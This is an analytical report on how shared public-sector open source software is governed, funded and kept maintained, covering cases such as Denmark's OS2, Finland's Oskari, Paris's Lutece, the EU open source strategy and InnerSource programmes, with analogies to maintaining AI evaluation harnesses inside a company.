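Platform Dienstverlening's *Roadmap & governance* describes two groups that make decisions for a different Dutch municipal project. A technical steering group meets on Mondays to make choices that affect the whole platform. It includes suppliers and software architects from the four largest cities and from Dimpact, an association of municipalities. A second group, made up of programme managers, decision-makers and suppliers, meets on Wednesdays to update the roadmap, divide up the assignments and arrange funding for them. The group that controls the roadmap can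 therefore also fund it. Suppliers bring technical knowledge to both groups, but they also get a say in choosing work that they may be paid to do.

In OS2, each product typically has a steering group, a product owner and a broad user group, and the members that take part in the product make the decisions. The secretariat checks that they follow the common rules. The details vary, but the FlytJord contract and the researchers' account suggest that a request usually goes through these steps:

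1. A municipality's local administrator submits the request through the product's support channel.
2. OS2 records it and includes it in the next round of setting priorities.
3. The product owner and the technical steering group work out where it belongs in the plan, within the budget that the participating members have agreed.
4. A supplier writes the code.
5. Ideally, somebody other than that supplier checks the code before it goes into the shared version.

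A municipality whose request ranks low can still pursue it. Those that need extra functions in OS2valghalla can develop additional modules, which OS2 then manages and shares with everyone. Oskari's modular design likewise lets other organisations build what the Survey considers too specialised or less urgent. This makes decisions about priorities somewhat less contentious, since the group has to agree only on the common core.

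An evaluation harness could be divided similarly, with a shared core and tests that each team writes for itself. Anthropic's split between infrastructure teams and test writers is already close to this. Teams would then mainly disagree about changes to the core, such as a new way of running sandboxes that helps one team but breaks another's tests.

Oskari's technical steering committee has representatives from the Survey and the paying members, though anyone can ask to join. It meets monthly to rank outstanding requests and oversee the work, while a separate governance board discusses the general direction. But the Survey employs nearly all the people who do the work, so even when the committee ranks a request first, in practice the Survey decides how many people work on it and for how long.

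Developers outside the Survey can also write changes, which the Survey's staff review. Paris has a similar rule for Lutece, its platform for online city services, where a review committee set up by the city decides whether to accept code from outsiders. The main sponsor therefore controls both what its own developers write and which outside contributions are accepted.

*Public Sector Open Source Software Projects* (2023), the full study behind Linåker's account of Oskari, compares public projects with the popular model of open source as a crowd of volunteers. In the six mature projects it examined, 5 to 15 developers typically did 80 per cent of the work, and the procedures for development and checking were usually formal and quite rigid. An AI developer's internal tools would probably also depend on a small group, so these projects are a better comparison than those run by a crowd of volunteers.

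### Keeping coding apart from checking

OS2 tries to have different people write the code and check its quality. Linåker and colleagues say this is meant to encourage openness and reduce risk. A supplier that checks its own work has an interest in approving it, and may not notice that outsiders can't understand the code. A second firm reviewing the code will quickly find out whether it is explained well enough.

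A municipality can become dependent on a supplier even when the code is open. The licence allows it to hire another firm, but that helps little if only the original firm knows how the program works. OS2forms uses three suppliers to reduce this risk. The National Land Survey of Finland draws developers from several consultancies so that more than one firm learns to work on Oskari.

The separation doesn't always hold. OS2 has about 65 suppliers but regularly works with only 10 to 15. For some projects, a single trusted supplier both writes and checks the code, while the product owner or the users monitor it. A part-time product owner who isn't a programmer would struggle to find a subtle fault.

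Outside auditors also check some products. OS2faktor Login, which municipalities use to confirm the identity of people logging in, has to meet a national standard. A state-authorised auditor examines its compliance every year, according to its supplier, Digital Identity, in *OS2faktor Login*. The audit covers the standard's requirements, so it doesn't replace a review of each change to the code.

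AI developers could apply the same principle to evaluation harnesses, though this goes beyond anything the associations have tried. A team preparing a model for release might change a grading program because it rejects correct answers. The change may be a good repair, but it also raises the team's own scores. If someone from another team had to approve every change to shared graders, the company would have a second opinion and at least one other person who understood the code. These reviews would take staff time, which is the third of the recurring costs and probably the easiest to leave out of a budget.

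### A neutral home for the code

A steward is a neutral body that hosts and looks after shared software for the organisations that use it. Linåker and Muto recommend that public bodies use stewards to pool money and run joint projects. In several of the success stories they collected, a large city or region built the software and a separate body later took on some of the responsibility. Barcelona did this with Decidim, a platform for citizen participation, and Valencia with gvSIG, a set of tools for geographical data. Both projects needed a capable city or region to build the software and then help others take part.

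A steward can take several forms. OS2, VNG and Open Cities each serve members with a range of needs, while Decidim and gvSIG each have their own association. Estonia and Finland founded a joint institute in 2017 to manage X-Road, software for exchanging data between government systems. *Open Source Software in the Public Sector* (Linåker, Robles and colleagues, 2023) describes IMIO, a Belgian service company co-owned by 120 Walloon municipalities. Some groups manage without a formal body. Swedish public bodies jointly developed add-ons for the video-calling program Jitsi and keep the code in a government agency's GitHub account, but Linåker and Muto caution that this collaboration was still young.

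A steward can take over a project that a public body started. According to Civic Tech Field Guide, staff at the Czech Finance Ministry developed Cityvizor, which lets residents look through their municipality's budget, and Open Cities (Otevřená města) now runs and develops it. The statutes of Open Cities also allow it to take in other people's projects and, under a separate contract, to buy technology on behalf of several members at once.

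OS2 doesn't fully accept the label "code steward". The abstract of a 2022 FOSDEM talk, *Lessons from the Danish OS2*, states that OS2 is neither a development house nor "code stewards", and that it supports development and maintenance. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since OS2 manages projects and contracts while other people look after the code. But a project can have a well-run steward and still lack anyone who can repair the software, so it matters which of these jobs a steward does.

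Good rules aren't enough to keep a steward operating either. Denmark's second public sector OSPO, 4S, covered health software and had formal maintenance procedures and clear responsibilities for code and documentation, as the sector's regulations require. By 2025 its work was on hold, which Digitaliseringsstyrelsen attributes partly to a lack of political support and secure funding. OS2, which has a looser structure and paying members, was still active.

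Inside a company, the nearest equivalent to a steward would be a central tools team whose manager isn't responsible for any of the models under test. It wouldn't need to be a separate legal body, because one employer already owns the code and signs the contracts. The tools team could take over a harness from the team that built it, much as VNG was meant to take over Signalen from Amsterdam. This would relieve the founding team of the cost only if the company also moved the engineers or the money. Otherwise the same people would still be repairing the harness.

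The country indicators in *Advancing Digital Government* would count stewards, their projects, participating public bodies and the annual budget. Signalen would look well supported on those measures because it has 16 payers, but none of them would show what share of the cost or work comes from the largest contributor.

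## Does shared public code stay maintained?

Some shared public code stays maintained for decades, but the clearest long-lived example depends on a single city, and nobody appears to have counted the projects that were abandoned.

Code can remain available long after people have stopped repairing it. Drupal 7, an old version of a popular program for building websites, reached end of life on 5 January 2025. Anyone can still download it, but its community no longer issues fixes or security warnings. *Public Code Must Survive the Contract*, an editorial in the trade publication The Drop Times, uses this example to argue that the hard test for public software begins when the first contract ends. Somebody has to keep paying for upgrades, security work and current documentation, and a different supplier should be able to take over. Users can be happy with a project even when no other supplier could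 take it over.

### Open code with one supplier

*Soft-lockins in Public Sector Acquisitions of Open Source Software-solutions* (Persson and Linåker, 2024) describes a platform that municipalities in one EU country use to put forms and applications online. It reports that more than 190 municipalities use the platform, about 65 per cent of the country's total. The code is open, but only one company offers it as a hosted service. The paper calls the result a "soft lock-in" because the supplier's superior knowledge of the code, not the licence, keeps customers from leaving.

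The two researchers held nine interviews with eight people. Five worked for municipalities, one was a consultant programmer, one came from a firm that had considered becoming a second supplier, and one had founded the main supplier. The researchers also read minutes from the users' association and two technical reports, and the interviewees checked the findings. They chose the case because they already knew it well, and Persson works for a municipality. Their account is detailed and includes the supplier's version of events, but a single case can't show how common such dependence is.

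| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Five municipalities start the platform with EU money, and one supplier writes most of it |
| 2014 | The platform goes into service |
| 2018 | The users' association picks "future-proof management" as its most important topic and agrees on better documentation |
| 2019 | A possible second supplier tries to contribute and reports thin documentation and no automated tests |
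| 2022 | A municipality with its own programmers tries to contribute and reports much the same problems |

When the EU money ended, one municipality received the copyright, and a foundation that already maintained the underlying software framework was supposed to maintain the platform too. The municipalities lacked the skills to review code, so they left that to the main supplier, which would do it on request. The supplier believed that the municipalities were still the maintainers and that it only had to supply documentation when asked. Municipalities and competing suppliers held differing views, and Persson and Linåker write that "everyone was pointing at each other".

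Competitors were unwilling to let the main supplier, a rival, review their code. The supplier said nobody had ever asked it for such a review. Both can be true, because a firm that expects a rival to judge its code may never submit any.

The municipalities increased their dependence on the existing supplier. Their tenders typically required bidders to have between two and twenty earlier customers, which only that supplier could show. When a contract was about to expire, they tended to extend it instead of inviting new bids. Larger municipalities ordered new functions directly from the supplier, and others only found out afterwards, though they would gladly have helped specify and pay for the work.

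The supplier did respond to the 2019 report by revising the documentation, and it heard nothing more until the 2022 report repeated the complaints. It tests the software before each release but doesn't publish those tests with the code, so an outsider who changes one part can't easily tell whether another part has broken. The supplier says that municipalities can configure the platform in too many ways to test them all, and that no customer has explicitly required published tests.

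Most users like the platform. They consider it more stable and secure than many other municipal systems, and they accept slower development in return. So the supplier is maintaining the code, but the municipalities have no second organisation that could take over if the supplier closed, lost its best programmers or raised its prices.

The case also qualifies the common argument that open source lets agencies help when software fails, because their staff can help in an emergency only if somebody has prepared the code for newcomers beforehand. In FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026), the former US official Christopher Steven Marcum discusses a Microsoft outage that cut off government email that November. He concedes that open source wouldn't have prevented the failure, but says it would have let agencies lend their own staff to look for the cause.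 The municipality that tried to contribute in 2022 had the legal right to do that kind of work, and it still ran into missing tests and unclear instructions.

Several interviewees wanted a steward, either a national body modelled on Denmark's OS2 or an international foundation such as Eclipse. The steward would take over responsibility for maintenance and ensure that documentation and tests exist. A shared list of requests would let municipalities discover common needs before one of them pays alone. Municipalities could also change their contracts to require suppliers to declare every outside component and deliver automated tests, and to stop demanding a long list of earlier customers. The main supplier was open to sharing the work but noted that checking other firms' code would take effort.

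Persson and Linåker did not test these proposals. The platform's history gives some reason for caution about the steward, because a foundation was supposed to be maintaining the code from the start.

Inside an AI developer, the team that wrote a shared evaluation harness could easily end up in the supplier's position. Other teams would be free to read and change the code but would have no safe way to change it. A company could check for this with little effort by asking an engineer from another team, once a year, to install the harness from its documentation and make one small repair. The municipal platform had two unplanned trials like this, and both produced a usable list of what was missing. Nobody followed up the first one properly, so the company would also need to decide who fixes what the engineer finds.

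### One owner for 25 years

The City of Paris has maintained Lutece, its platform for online city services, since 2001. Lutece has about 500 plugins, but its use outside Paris is modest.

Pooling therefore explains little of the software's survival. Paris needs the software for its own services and has a large IT department. The city's Open Source Program Office (OSPO) can't explain the survival either, because it has only one person, who could not keep 500 plugins working alone.

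A rough calculation shows why a committed owner matters more than the number of people who start a project. Suppose three maintainers begin it, each has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in any year, and nobody replaces them. The chance that at least one is still there after *t* years is 1 − (1 − 0.85^*t*)³, which is 83 per cent after five years but only 5 per cent after 25. A rate lower than the assumed 15 per cent would lengthen the timescale, but few projects would reach 25 years with only their original staff. Somebody has to keep replacing the people who leave, which Paris has had a reason to do.

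If Paris moved to another platform, Lutece's few outside users would probably struggle to maintain it alone. Signalen has a milder version of this problem, since Amsterdam provides two thirds of its development money. Having many users is not enough protection by itself, because the e-service platform also depends on one organisation even though more than 190 municipalities use it. Unlike that organisation, Paris uses the software it maintains, so a neglected fault hurts the people who would have to pay for the repair.

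Successful shared projects also need more maintenance as they grow. If each of the 500 plugins needed only two days of work a year, that would take 1,000 working days, or nearly five people full-time. A library of safety tests can grow in the same way, and Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, already gets less maintenance than it needs. The owner of such a library has to be willing to retire tests as well as add them.

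The Paris example is encouraging for an AI developer in one respect, because a company can name an owner immediately, even though it can't create a community of contributors by order. But Paris has had the same basic need for 25 years, and the needs of a team at a frontier developer may change sooner. If the owners of a harness switched to a newer one for their own work, they would no longer have a reason to repair the old one, even if other teams still used it. It would be safer to give maintenance to a team whose purpose is to serve the others, or to make the owners responsible for the handover.

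### What anyone has measured

Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. A researcher could estimate one by checking how many of the projects listed in a public catalogue in, say, 2018 still receive fixes. No such study seems to exist for public sector code, and there is little other measured evidence.

The best figure on concentration still comes from the six mature public projects in which a small core of developers did most of the work. The plan for that research, *Public Sector Open Source Software Projects*, identifies catalogues from Italy, France, the United States and other countries with more than 20,000 projects in total. The researchers planned to measure activity and the number of contributors across all the projects driven by public bodies, then choose six for close study. They required high development activity and preferred projects with a representative willing to talk.

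That is a sensible way to learn how established projects organise their work, but it leaves out abandoned ones. The figure of 5 to 15 developers therefore describes surviving projects, and an ordinary project in those catalogues probably has fewer. The researchers hypothesised that a project with strong public sponsors but few other users would see little reuse and declining quality, because too few people would find and fix faults. Lutece would be a good test of this, because it has lasted despite modest wider use.

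Official statistics mostly count how much shared code exists. In May 2026 the EU's catalogue of open source software listed 1,047 solutions, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026). The Commission's own code platform held 1,280 repositories and had over 4,500 registered users. These totals don't show how recently each project was updated.

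The same annexes contain one figure on what happens after funding ends. Since 2018, the EU's Next Generation Internet programme has spent about €190 million on more than 1,700 small projects, or roughly €110,000 each. Of these, 74 per cent continued after their first grant and 32 per cent obtained renewed or additional funding, so at least 42 per cent continued without such funding. However, the programme was aimed at small businesses and individual developers, who may care more about their own projects than a city does about a finished contract. The European Commission also doesn't say how long the projects continued.

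*Progress and trends in the national open source policies and legal frameworks* (Daxhelet and Karhu, 2026) compared 23 European countries for the European Commission's Open Source Observatory. It found that 20 had at least one open source policy, but progress on shared code repositories had stagnated, which leads to duplicated work. The comparison scored whether a country had such repositories but didn't assess whether the projects in them were still maintained.

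AI developers could measure whether shared code stays maintained more easily than governments can, because they control the code and the records of who ran it. Rather than choosing a few successful examples, a company could list every harness and test suite its teams relied on two years ago and look up which ones still run, who last repaired them, and how many people have changed the code since.

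### The EU's plan to pay for upkeep

The European Commission now treats maintenance as a problem in its own right. On 3 June 2026 it published an open source strategy as part of a larger plan to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) concedes that the €800 million the Commission has allocated to open source under the current long-term budget lacked a strategic focus on keeping projects going. It also reports that public administrations still struggle to sustain and reuse code, years after the Commission's previous strategy of 2020.

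The new Open Source Maintenance Instrument is supposed to pay for the maintenance and security of "essential components", the programs that other programs run on, such as operating systems and web servers. The Commission will list the open source software that leaves Europe most exposed, with help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The list will inform funding decisions, according to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which had asked for an EU fund of this sort. A separate contingency programme would keep copies of the most critical code and whatever is needed to turn it into working programs.

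The Instrument is also meant to enable Europe to fork projects, which means copying the code and developing it independently. The licence already allows anyone to do this, but the municipalities with the e-service platform had nobody who knew the code well enough. The Commission's plan therefore depends on paying people to learn these components before an emergency, which would cost money every year and produce few visible results.

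The passage that creates the Instrument sets neither a budget nor a starting date. *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), a response from the campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), puts the money for all measures in the strategy at €2 billion over seven years, which the EU "aims to mobilise". The Instrument would get part of this funding, which averages about €286 million a year. That annual funding is about 0.1 per cent of the €264 billion the EU spends each year, mostly on proprietary IT products and services. FSFE welcomes the strategy's direction but complains that it isn't binding and lacks concrete goals, milestones and secure funding.

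The Commission's one indicator for the Instrument is the share of dependencies on its critical list that receive "active support" through the Instrument. This has some merit because it starts from what Europe needs rather than what happens to be funded, but it is easy to distort. If the list has 200 entries and the Instrument supports 50, the score is 25 per cent. Cutting the list to 100 while keeping those 50 would double the score without supporting any more dependencies.

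The indicator also measures the help a component receives, not its condition. A component whose only maintainer has just resigned would count as a success if its grant were still running, while a healthy component that a large company maintains would count as a gap. The indicator alone wouldn't show these problems, but somebody could raise them when the Commission discusses progress with member states every year or reports to the European Parliament every three years.

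A city's e-service platform or Lutece would probably not qualify as an essential component. For public bodies' own applications, the Commission mainly offers guidance, better procurement rules and support for stewards. It plans to hand the reference code for the EU's digital identity wallet to a new foundation for long-term maintenance. The Eclipse Foundation praised this emphasis, arguing that code is at risk without lasting, neutral and professional stewardship. The Eclipse Foundation has an interest in that conclusion because it hosts open source projects, but the municipal case partly supports it.

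A developer could borrow the first step and list the tools its release decisions depend on before deciding which to fund. It would need a better indicator than the share of tools with a budget. The time since someone outside the founding team last successfully repaired a tool would be harder to manipulate, and the yearly exercise suggested above would provide it.

### Do the offices last?

An Open Source Program Office (OSPO) can help with shared code only while the office exists. The Linux Foundation's ninth annual OSPO survey, *The 2026 State of OSPOs and Open Source Management* (2026), covers organisations in general, so it is mostly a guide to the model and not to government OSPOs. *Navigating Open Source Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Carter, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of offices had stayed in the same part of their organisation for the previous two to three years.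 Carter, who leads research at the Linux Foundation, calls this an "unprecedented level of organizational stability".

If the other 43 per cent of offices had each moved once in two or three years, an average of 14 to 22 per cent would have moved each year. The true rate is probably lower, since some of them may be too new to have stayed anywhere for that long. Even so, two or three years in one department is short compared with the 25 years that some software has to work.

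The survey has the same survivorship bias as the study of mature projects, because closed offices don't answer questionnaires. *2026 State of OSPOs*, Dawn Foster's (2026) commentary on the results, reports that 64 per cent of the surviving offices began within the last five years. Foster wasn't surprised that the share of organisations with an office rises and falls from year to year. She joined Intel's office in 2005 and recalls that the company formed, disbanded and restructured it over the years.

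A move need not do damage if the staff and budget move too, but new offices struggle to secure both. In figures Dawn Foster quotes, the most common difficulties in setting one up are justifying the cost (37 per cent) and winning executive support (34 per cent). An office with these difficulties has a reason to follow its executives' current priorities.

The offices' work is changing. The share that make decisions about how employees identify security risks and build safer software rose from 37 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent in 2026, and 58 per cent now do some work related to AI. The Linux Foundation advertises that 79 per cent of offices take part in AI governance, but Carter describes that figure as a share of the offices already involved in AI governance, which fits better with the 58 per cent. Even an office that survives for ten years can drop a particular task in its third year, so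 a developer that gave its harness to such an office would need to protect the work of maintaining it as well as the office itself.

Public offices are also vulnerable to politics. Daxhelet and Karhu found setbacks in open source policy in six of the 23 countries they studied, namely Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Hungary, Malta, Serbia and Slovenia. Governments stopped introducing new policies, and old ones expired without replacement. The causes included changes of government, tight budgets and a lack of technical knowledge. In Hungary, support peaked around 2015 and has declined since. These setbacks were changes in policy, not office closures, but a national office has much less reason to exist without a policy to carry out.

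The US SHARE IT Act, which became law in December 2024, requires federal agencies to share custom-developed code with one another, whether employees or contractors wrote it, so that taxpayers don't pay twice for the same software. The government already had a catalogue, Code.gov, and in 2023 *Public Sector Open Source Software Projects* described plans to draw on it. Congress probably would not have passed the law if the catalogue had solved the problem. As Marcum notes in FedScoop, the law excludes commercial software, including the email and office programs that failed in the November 2026 outage.

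It isn't clear how many agencies comply with the Act, or what condition Code.gov's listings are in, so the American record provides little evidence about whether shared federal code stays maintained. Companies can still learn from the law's design, because it concerns sharing inside one government and doesn't depend on publication. An AI developer's chief executive could quickly issue a similar order giving every team access to the harness, but that wouldn't by itself give anyone the time to fix it. Other teams might also come to rely on code whose authors had never agreed to support it.

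Linåker and colleagues argue that an OSPO should ideally fade away. If they are right, a closure can be a success, but from outside it looks much the same as a closure caused by a budget cut. A survey that counted only surviving offices would miss both kinds.

One way to tell the two apart is to check whether, after the office closes, teams still know which licences they may use, whom to ask before releasing code and who maintains each shared tool. If they do, the office has done its job. At a frontier developer, teams would have to know who maintains each shared tool before anyone closed the office. The maintainers of a harness would need their own budget and a manager who stays responsible for them.

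## Does sharing work when the code stays inside one organisation?

Sharing can work inside one organisation, but somebody has to find time to review other teams' changes. That is harder than giving every team access to the code, and few employers reward it.

A frontier developer would keep much of its safety tooling private, so it can't simply copy the cities and ministries that publish their code. InnerSource, the use of open source working methods inside an organisation, is a closer precedent. Most of the research on it comes from companies, so this part of the comparison relies less on an analogy with government.

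### How a change gets in

According to Hattori's master's thesis, *InnerSource Circumplex Model* (2025), the publisher Tim O'Reilly introduced the idea of "inner sourcing" in 2000. The InnerSource Commons Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the practice, has four principles: colleagues can find the code and its documentation, the team that owns the code explains its plans and decisions, that team mentors people who want to contribute, and contributing is voluntary.

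A change usually goes through these steps:

1. A team keeps its code in a repository, a store that records every version, and lets the rest of the organisation read it.
2. An engineer on another team finds a fault, or needs something the code can't yet do, and raises it with the maintainers.
3. The engineer makes the change in a separate copy and proposes it to the maintainers.
4. A named maintainer reviews the change and accepts it, rejects it or asks for improvements.
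5. If the maintainer accepts it, every team gets the change in the next version, and somebody has to keep it working from then on.

Making source code visible across an organisation is easy, and some organisations stop there. *The Big One(s)*, a collection of written answers to a 2020 survey on InnerSource, includes several complaints about the misconception that visible source code is enough. In another answer, a respondent points out that maintainers who don't know who uses their code can hardly add a feature without the risk of breaking something for a user. In an evaluation harness, such a change could alter another team's scores without anyone noticing.

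*Investigating applicability of inner source on small development teams* (Krantz, Linåker and Höst, 2022) describes two ways to organise the maintenance of shared code. A company can provide a platform where anyone may host a project, as SAP, IBM and Nokia have done. Alternatively, a core team can take over one critical piece of software, sometimes with money from other divisions, and make it available to everyone. Philips Healthcare and Alcatel-Lucent did this.

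The three researchers combined the two in a design for an international software firm's Swedish office, which had two teams of 20 to 25 people. A core team would maintain shared frameworks and templates, and could restrict who changed them. Engineers could also share smaller modules as "open components", with no owner, no quality requirements and no promise of repairs. The firm had not yet built any of this, so the design was untested.

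An AI developer could divide its safety tools in the same way. A researcher could share an experimental test as an open component without having to maintain it for years, while a core team maintained the harness and every test that informs a release decision. The company would have to label the two kinds clearly, or its internal safety review unit might rely on a test that nobody maintains.

### Why public offices would rather publish

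Linåker and colleagues found in their interviews that public sector OSPOs mostly prefer full openness to InnerSource. The representative of Italy's national office called InnerSource "some unnecessary step" that takes a lot of time for little benefit, because other contributors are likely to come from other administrations. France has a platform where government bodies can see one another's internal code, but its national office focuses on working in public. The local offices are small, so they don't promote InnerSource. Cities such as Paris share their software by publishing it.

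The institution-centric offices, which serve one large organisation from within, are more interested in InnerSource. They typically have platforms where all staff can see and contribute to one another's code, but little formal process and few incentives to encourage this. They regard InnerSource as a second choice, mainly for code that the institution can't publish, but also as a good way to prepare a project for publication and develop staff skills.

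The Italian argument depends on where help is likely to come from. If three programmers in one ministry understand a system and thirty more work for other ministries, publishing the code is a good way to reach the thirty. The likely contributors to a confidential safety test already work for the AI developer, and inviting outsiders would expose the test. InnerSource is an unnecessary step only for an organisation that could publish the code instead. The local offices' reason, their small size, doesn't apply to a company with many engineering teams.

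The argument for making code public is stronger for tools that contain no secrets. The code that starts a sandbox or records a score can be public even if the test questions are not, and outsiders can then help maintain it. A developer would need InnerSource mainly for the confidential tests and the code connecting them to its models.

So the offices' preference for openness is only weak evidence against InnerSource at an AI developer. The experience of the institution-centric offices is more worrying because they are the public offices most like a company's. Linåker and colleagues report that widespread use of InnerSource remains difficult there, even though the platforms exist.

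### What a Swedish agency expects

In *Adopting InnerSource in a Public Sector Organization*, Usman, Linåker and colleagues (2026) asked staff at the Swedish Transport Administration, the agency responsible for the country's roads and railways, about adopting InnerSource. The agency's IT division has about 1,700 employees and contractors, including 350 to 400 developers and architects. An estimated 80 to 90 teams work on 400 to 500 applications.

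The researchers interviewed four developers, two team leads, two managers and an architect for half an hour each. They also used notes from an internal workshop with 13 participants, two of whom were interviewees, so the findings come from 20 people.

Four of the nine interviewees gave reuse as the main reason to adopt InnerSource, while two mentioned better cooperation between teams and two mentioned faster, cheaper development. Interviewees also hoped for less maintenance work, which the workshop participants didn't list. The workshop participants thought InnerSource could improve quality, speed up innovation and make the agency a more attractive employer.

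The table pairs the main obstacles with the suggestions that seem to address them. The researchers list the two separately, so the pairing is partly an interpretation.

| Obstacle | Who raised it | Suggested improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Little habit of open collaboration | Interviewees and workshop | Support and guidance from upper management |
| Doubt about who owns shared code | Interviewees and workshop | Clear rules and appointed owners |
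| Teams that work in isolation | Interviewees and workshop | Chat channels, hackathons and demonstrations |
| Code that other teams can't see | Interviewees and workshop | An internal platform listing code, owners and contacts |
| Poor documentation | Interviewees and workshop | Better documentation, perhaps written by AI |
| No time, or own work comes first | Interviewees | Time set aside for shared work |
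| Security clearance | Interviewees | No specific suggestion |

Four interviewees raised the question of ownership. One said that anyone who starts a shared project might end up as "the only one who maintains the code", which could scare people off. The workshop participants also thought that people avoid contributing because they do not want to become maintainers. Appointing an owner would remove that fear, but the owner would need enough time for the job.

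Usman and colleagues found security clearance to be the obstacle least typical of industry. Some interviewees considered their products too sensitive to show even to colleagues, which makes sense at an agency with a role in national security. An AI developer may have similar limits on, for example, a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. It could share the harness with all its teams and the test with only a few people, but those few would then have to maintain the test without much help.

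The study is good evidence of what staff worry about, but it can't show whether InnerSource works. The agency had no established InnerSource practices at the time, only a small set of repositories on an internal platform, so the participants were describing their expectations. Nine interviews also give little indication of how common each opinion is among several hundred developers. One of the four researchers works for the agency and selected the interviewees, though he didn't take part in the interviews.

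The obstacles closely match those in earlier studies of companies, which makes the list more credible. One interviewee thought the problem was "just culture and mentality" and had nothing to do with government work. Usman and colleagues warn against applying the results to public bodies in general, because many have small IT departments and buy their software. That limitation matters less for a frontier developer, which has many engineers of its own.

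### How Huawei rewarded contributions

Huawei, a Chinese technology company with almost 200,000 employees, has tried to overcome several of these obstacles with rewards. *Knights and Gold Stars* (Dey, Jiang and Fitzgerald, 2022) describes the programme. Jiang works for Huawei.

The company reintroduced InnerSource in late 2019, and several engineers complained about the lack of incentives. The company drew up a reward programme in the second half of 2020 and promoted it more widely in 2021. A company-wide InnerSource Foundation, whose members include the president of every product line, approves the policies. Its approval reassures lower-level managers that their superiors want people to do InnerSource work.

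Each shared project has a management committee of maintainers and other interested parties, including managers. The committee has to make sure that the right people get credit for a contribution and that they aren't left with an unreasonable amount of maintenance. The second duty addresses the fear the Swedish interviewees described, but Dey and colleagues don't report how the committees carry it out.

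Huawei employees earn points for code, documentation, fault reports, reviews and technical discussions. The points never expire, but someone who stops contributing can fall behind colleagues who continue. Each higher rank requires exponentially more contributions. Huawei also gives awards with prize money, which the table shows as shares of the total awards budget.

| Level | Award | Awards per year | Share of budget for each | Share in total |
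|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Star, monthly | 120 | 0.25% | 30% |
| Individual | Knight, for the best Star winners | 10 | 2.4% | 24% |
| Project | Timely Incentive, monthly | 60 | 0.25% | 15% |
| Project | Gold Badge | 9 | 1–5% | 22% |
| Division | Black Land | 3 | 3% | 9% |

At Huawei, individuals receive 54 per cent of the award money, projects 37 per cent and divisions 9 per cent. The company relied more on reputation than on money because paying people for something they already enjoy can weaken their interest in it. Dey and colleagues argue that the awards are too rare to have this effect, but they didn't test that.

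The small share for divisions could be a weakness, because contributors need their managers to release them from other work. The Black Land awards go to research centres that build an InnerSource culture and encourage more people to take part. Elsewhere, a manager whose engineer spends a day a week on another team's code loses that day's work and may get nothing in return.

After the programme began, the number of contributors, the number of departments and the total amount of shared code all rose sharply. Fewer new projects started in the first half of 2022, but Dey and colleagues expected more in the second half because that had happened in 2021.

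The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish how much of the growth in participation the rewards caused. That would take a randomised trial, which they consider very difficult at Huawei's scale. They think the rewards probably helped, because engineers had asked for incentives and several liked the proposal. But Huawei also introduced new committees, an internal portal and training, any of which could have increased participation.

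The results also measure activity, not the condition of the code. A company that awards points for contributions should expect more of them, including some that nobody needed, and every extra line adds to the upkeep. Huawei does consider documentation, the handling of requests and usefulness to users when it selects projects for awards. But Dey and colleagues give no figures on how quickly maintainers fixed faults or whether the earliest projects still worked, which would be the most important results for a safety harness.

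An AI developer could run a smaller experiment by introducing the rewards to a randomly chosen half of its teams first and comparing how long each half takes to repair the tools it owns. The comparison would be imperfect because the teams use one another's tools, but it would provide better evidence than a company-wide launch.

### Time, credit and middle managers

The largest survey here, InnerSource Commons' *State of InnerSource 2024* (2024), had 118 respondents. InnerSource Commons recruited them mainly through its own community, and most were experienced in InnerSource, so their employers probably take it more seriously than other organisations do. The survey ran in the winter of 2023–24, and a newer edition came out in December 2025.

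Over half the respondents agreed that executives explicitly supported InnerSource, but only 22 per cent said their organisation gave people time to contribute. Fifteen per cent worked for organisations that rewarded contributions, and 14 per cent for ones that considered them in promotions. A fifth said their InnerSource projects didn't accept contributions from other teams. The most common projects included libraries and internal tools, the category an evaluation harness would fall into.

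Hattori used 59 of the more complete responses to compare the obstacles facing beginners and experienced organisations. Organisational culture was an obstacle for 91 per cent of those running a pilot and 64 per cent of those with a growing or mature programme. Lack of time to contribute was an obstacle for 55 per cent of the pilot group and 73 per cent of the growing and mature group. In the latter group, 59 per cent also named lack of time to review code, which was not among the top three obstacles at any earlier stage.

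These groups are small (59 per cent is 13 people out of 22). Hattori also compared different organisations at different stages instead of following the same ones over time, so any that gave up early are missing from the later stages. But the pattern is plausible, since a project has few changes to review until other teams start using it.

Reviewing can become a large part of somebody's job. If ten teams each propose two changes a month to a shared harness, and each change takes three hours to review, reviews take 60 hours a month, or about 40 per cent of one engineer's time, not counting the maintainers' own repairs. If nobody has planned for those hours, the proposals will wait, and the teams that made them will be tempted to keep private copies. One respondent to the 2024 survey found it easier to "just fork and build my own" than to deal with the people who owned the code, although the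 reason in that case was the owners' personality.

Engineers also need credit for this work in their ordinary performance assessments. According to *The Big One(s)*, some teams don't count InnerSource contributions towards a developer's sprint points, which many teams use to plan and measure their work. An engineer who repairs another team's tool can then look less productive than a colleague who ignores it. Prizes only partly solve this problem. Huawei gives individual awards to at most 120 people a year, although its points system covers many more.

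Middle managers usually decide whether an engineer has time to work on shared code. Dey and colleagues explain that these managers tend to put local work first because InnerSource brings their own division no immediate benefit. Krantz and colleagues saw similar pressure at the software firm, where management wanted staff to spend their hours on billable work. Staff had little or no time between projects, and they seldom spent the time set aside for documentation on writing it.

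In Hattori's analysis, lack of support from middle managers was an obstacle for 79 per cent of organisations in early adoption and 50 per cent of those with growing or mature programmes. Senior approval is evidently not enough if middle managers still have the same deadlines as before. An AI developer could lower a team's other targets to allow for the time its engineers spend on shared tools, or pay the team for that time from a central budget.

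Hattori lists payments between departments as a possible incentive, but these can be complicated in a company with several legal entities, because tax rules may govern what one subsidiary charges another. In both the international and the Japanese data, concern about this was associated with the size of the organisation. A developer with offices in several countries might find it simpler to employ the maintainers centrally than to have its teams bill one another.

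### If AI agents write the changes

AI coding agents could weaken the case for InnerSource by making software much easier to write. InnerSource Commons' *InnerSource and AI* asks whether reuse still matters when AI can recreate software on demand. Its companion guidance, *Risks and Guardrails*, recommends treating an AI agent like any outside contributor, whose code somebody must review and test before adding it to a system.

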